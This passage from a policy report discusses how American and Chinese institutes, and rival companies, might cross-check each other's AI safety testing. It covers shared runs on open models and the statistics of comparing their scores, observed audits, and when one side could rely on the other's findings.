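An American and a Chinese institute could download the same open model, run the same tasks and exchange their logs, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did in 2024. Both would learn whether the other's testers were competent, and neither would have to give the other access to a secret model. They would need enough runs to tell a real disagreement from chance. If the model succeeds half the time and each team makes *n* independent runs, the gap between their scores will stay within about 1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ *n*) in 95% of cases. That is 14 percentage points for 100 runs each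 and 4.4 points for 1,000.

Companies might do something similar with products already on sale, since a rival can test those as an ordinary customer. Even that is hard to arrange between companies in the same country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly reached an agreement in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

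**Observed audits.** The Asia Society warns that the AI rivalry leaves any safety talks vulnerable to concerns about access and verification, and an observed audit would raise both. The two sides would have to agree which testers to watch and what the observers could see. Chinese observers could not attend the American tests that are now classified. Observers could begin with the other side's tests of an open model, where the testing method is the only secret at risk.

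**Reliance on a finding.** The ranking is least reliable for this step because the step's place in it depends on the finding. American officials could act on a Chinese report that a Chinese model can break into power grids even if they had never observed a Chinese audit, since China would gain little by inventing the finding and the precautions would be worth taking anyway. Before relying on a Chinese report that the same model is harmless, they would need all the earlier steps and probably an American test of the model. The FAA has not relied on a Chinese finding that an airliner is safe, even though it could fly the airliner itself.
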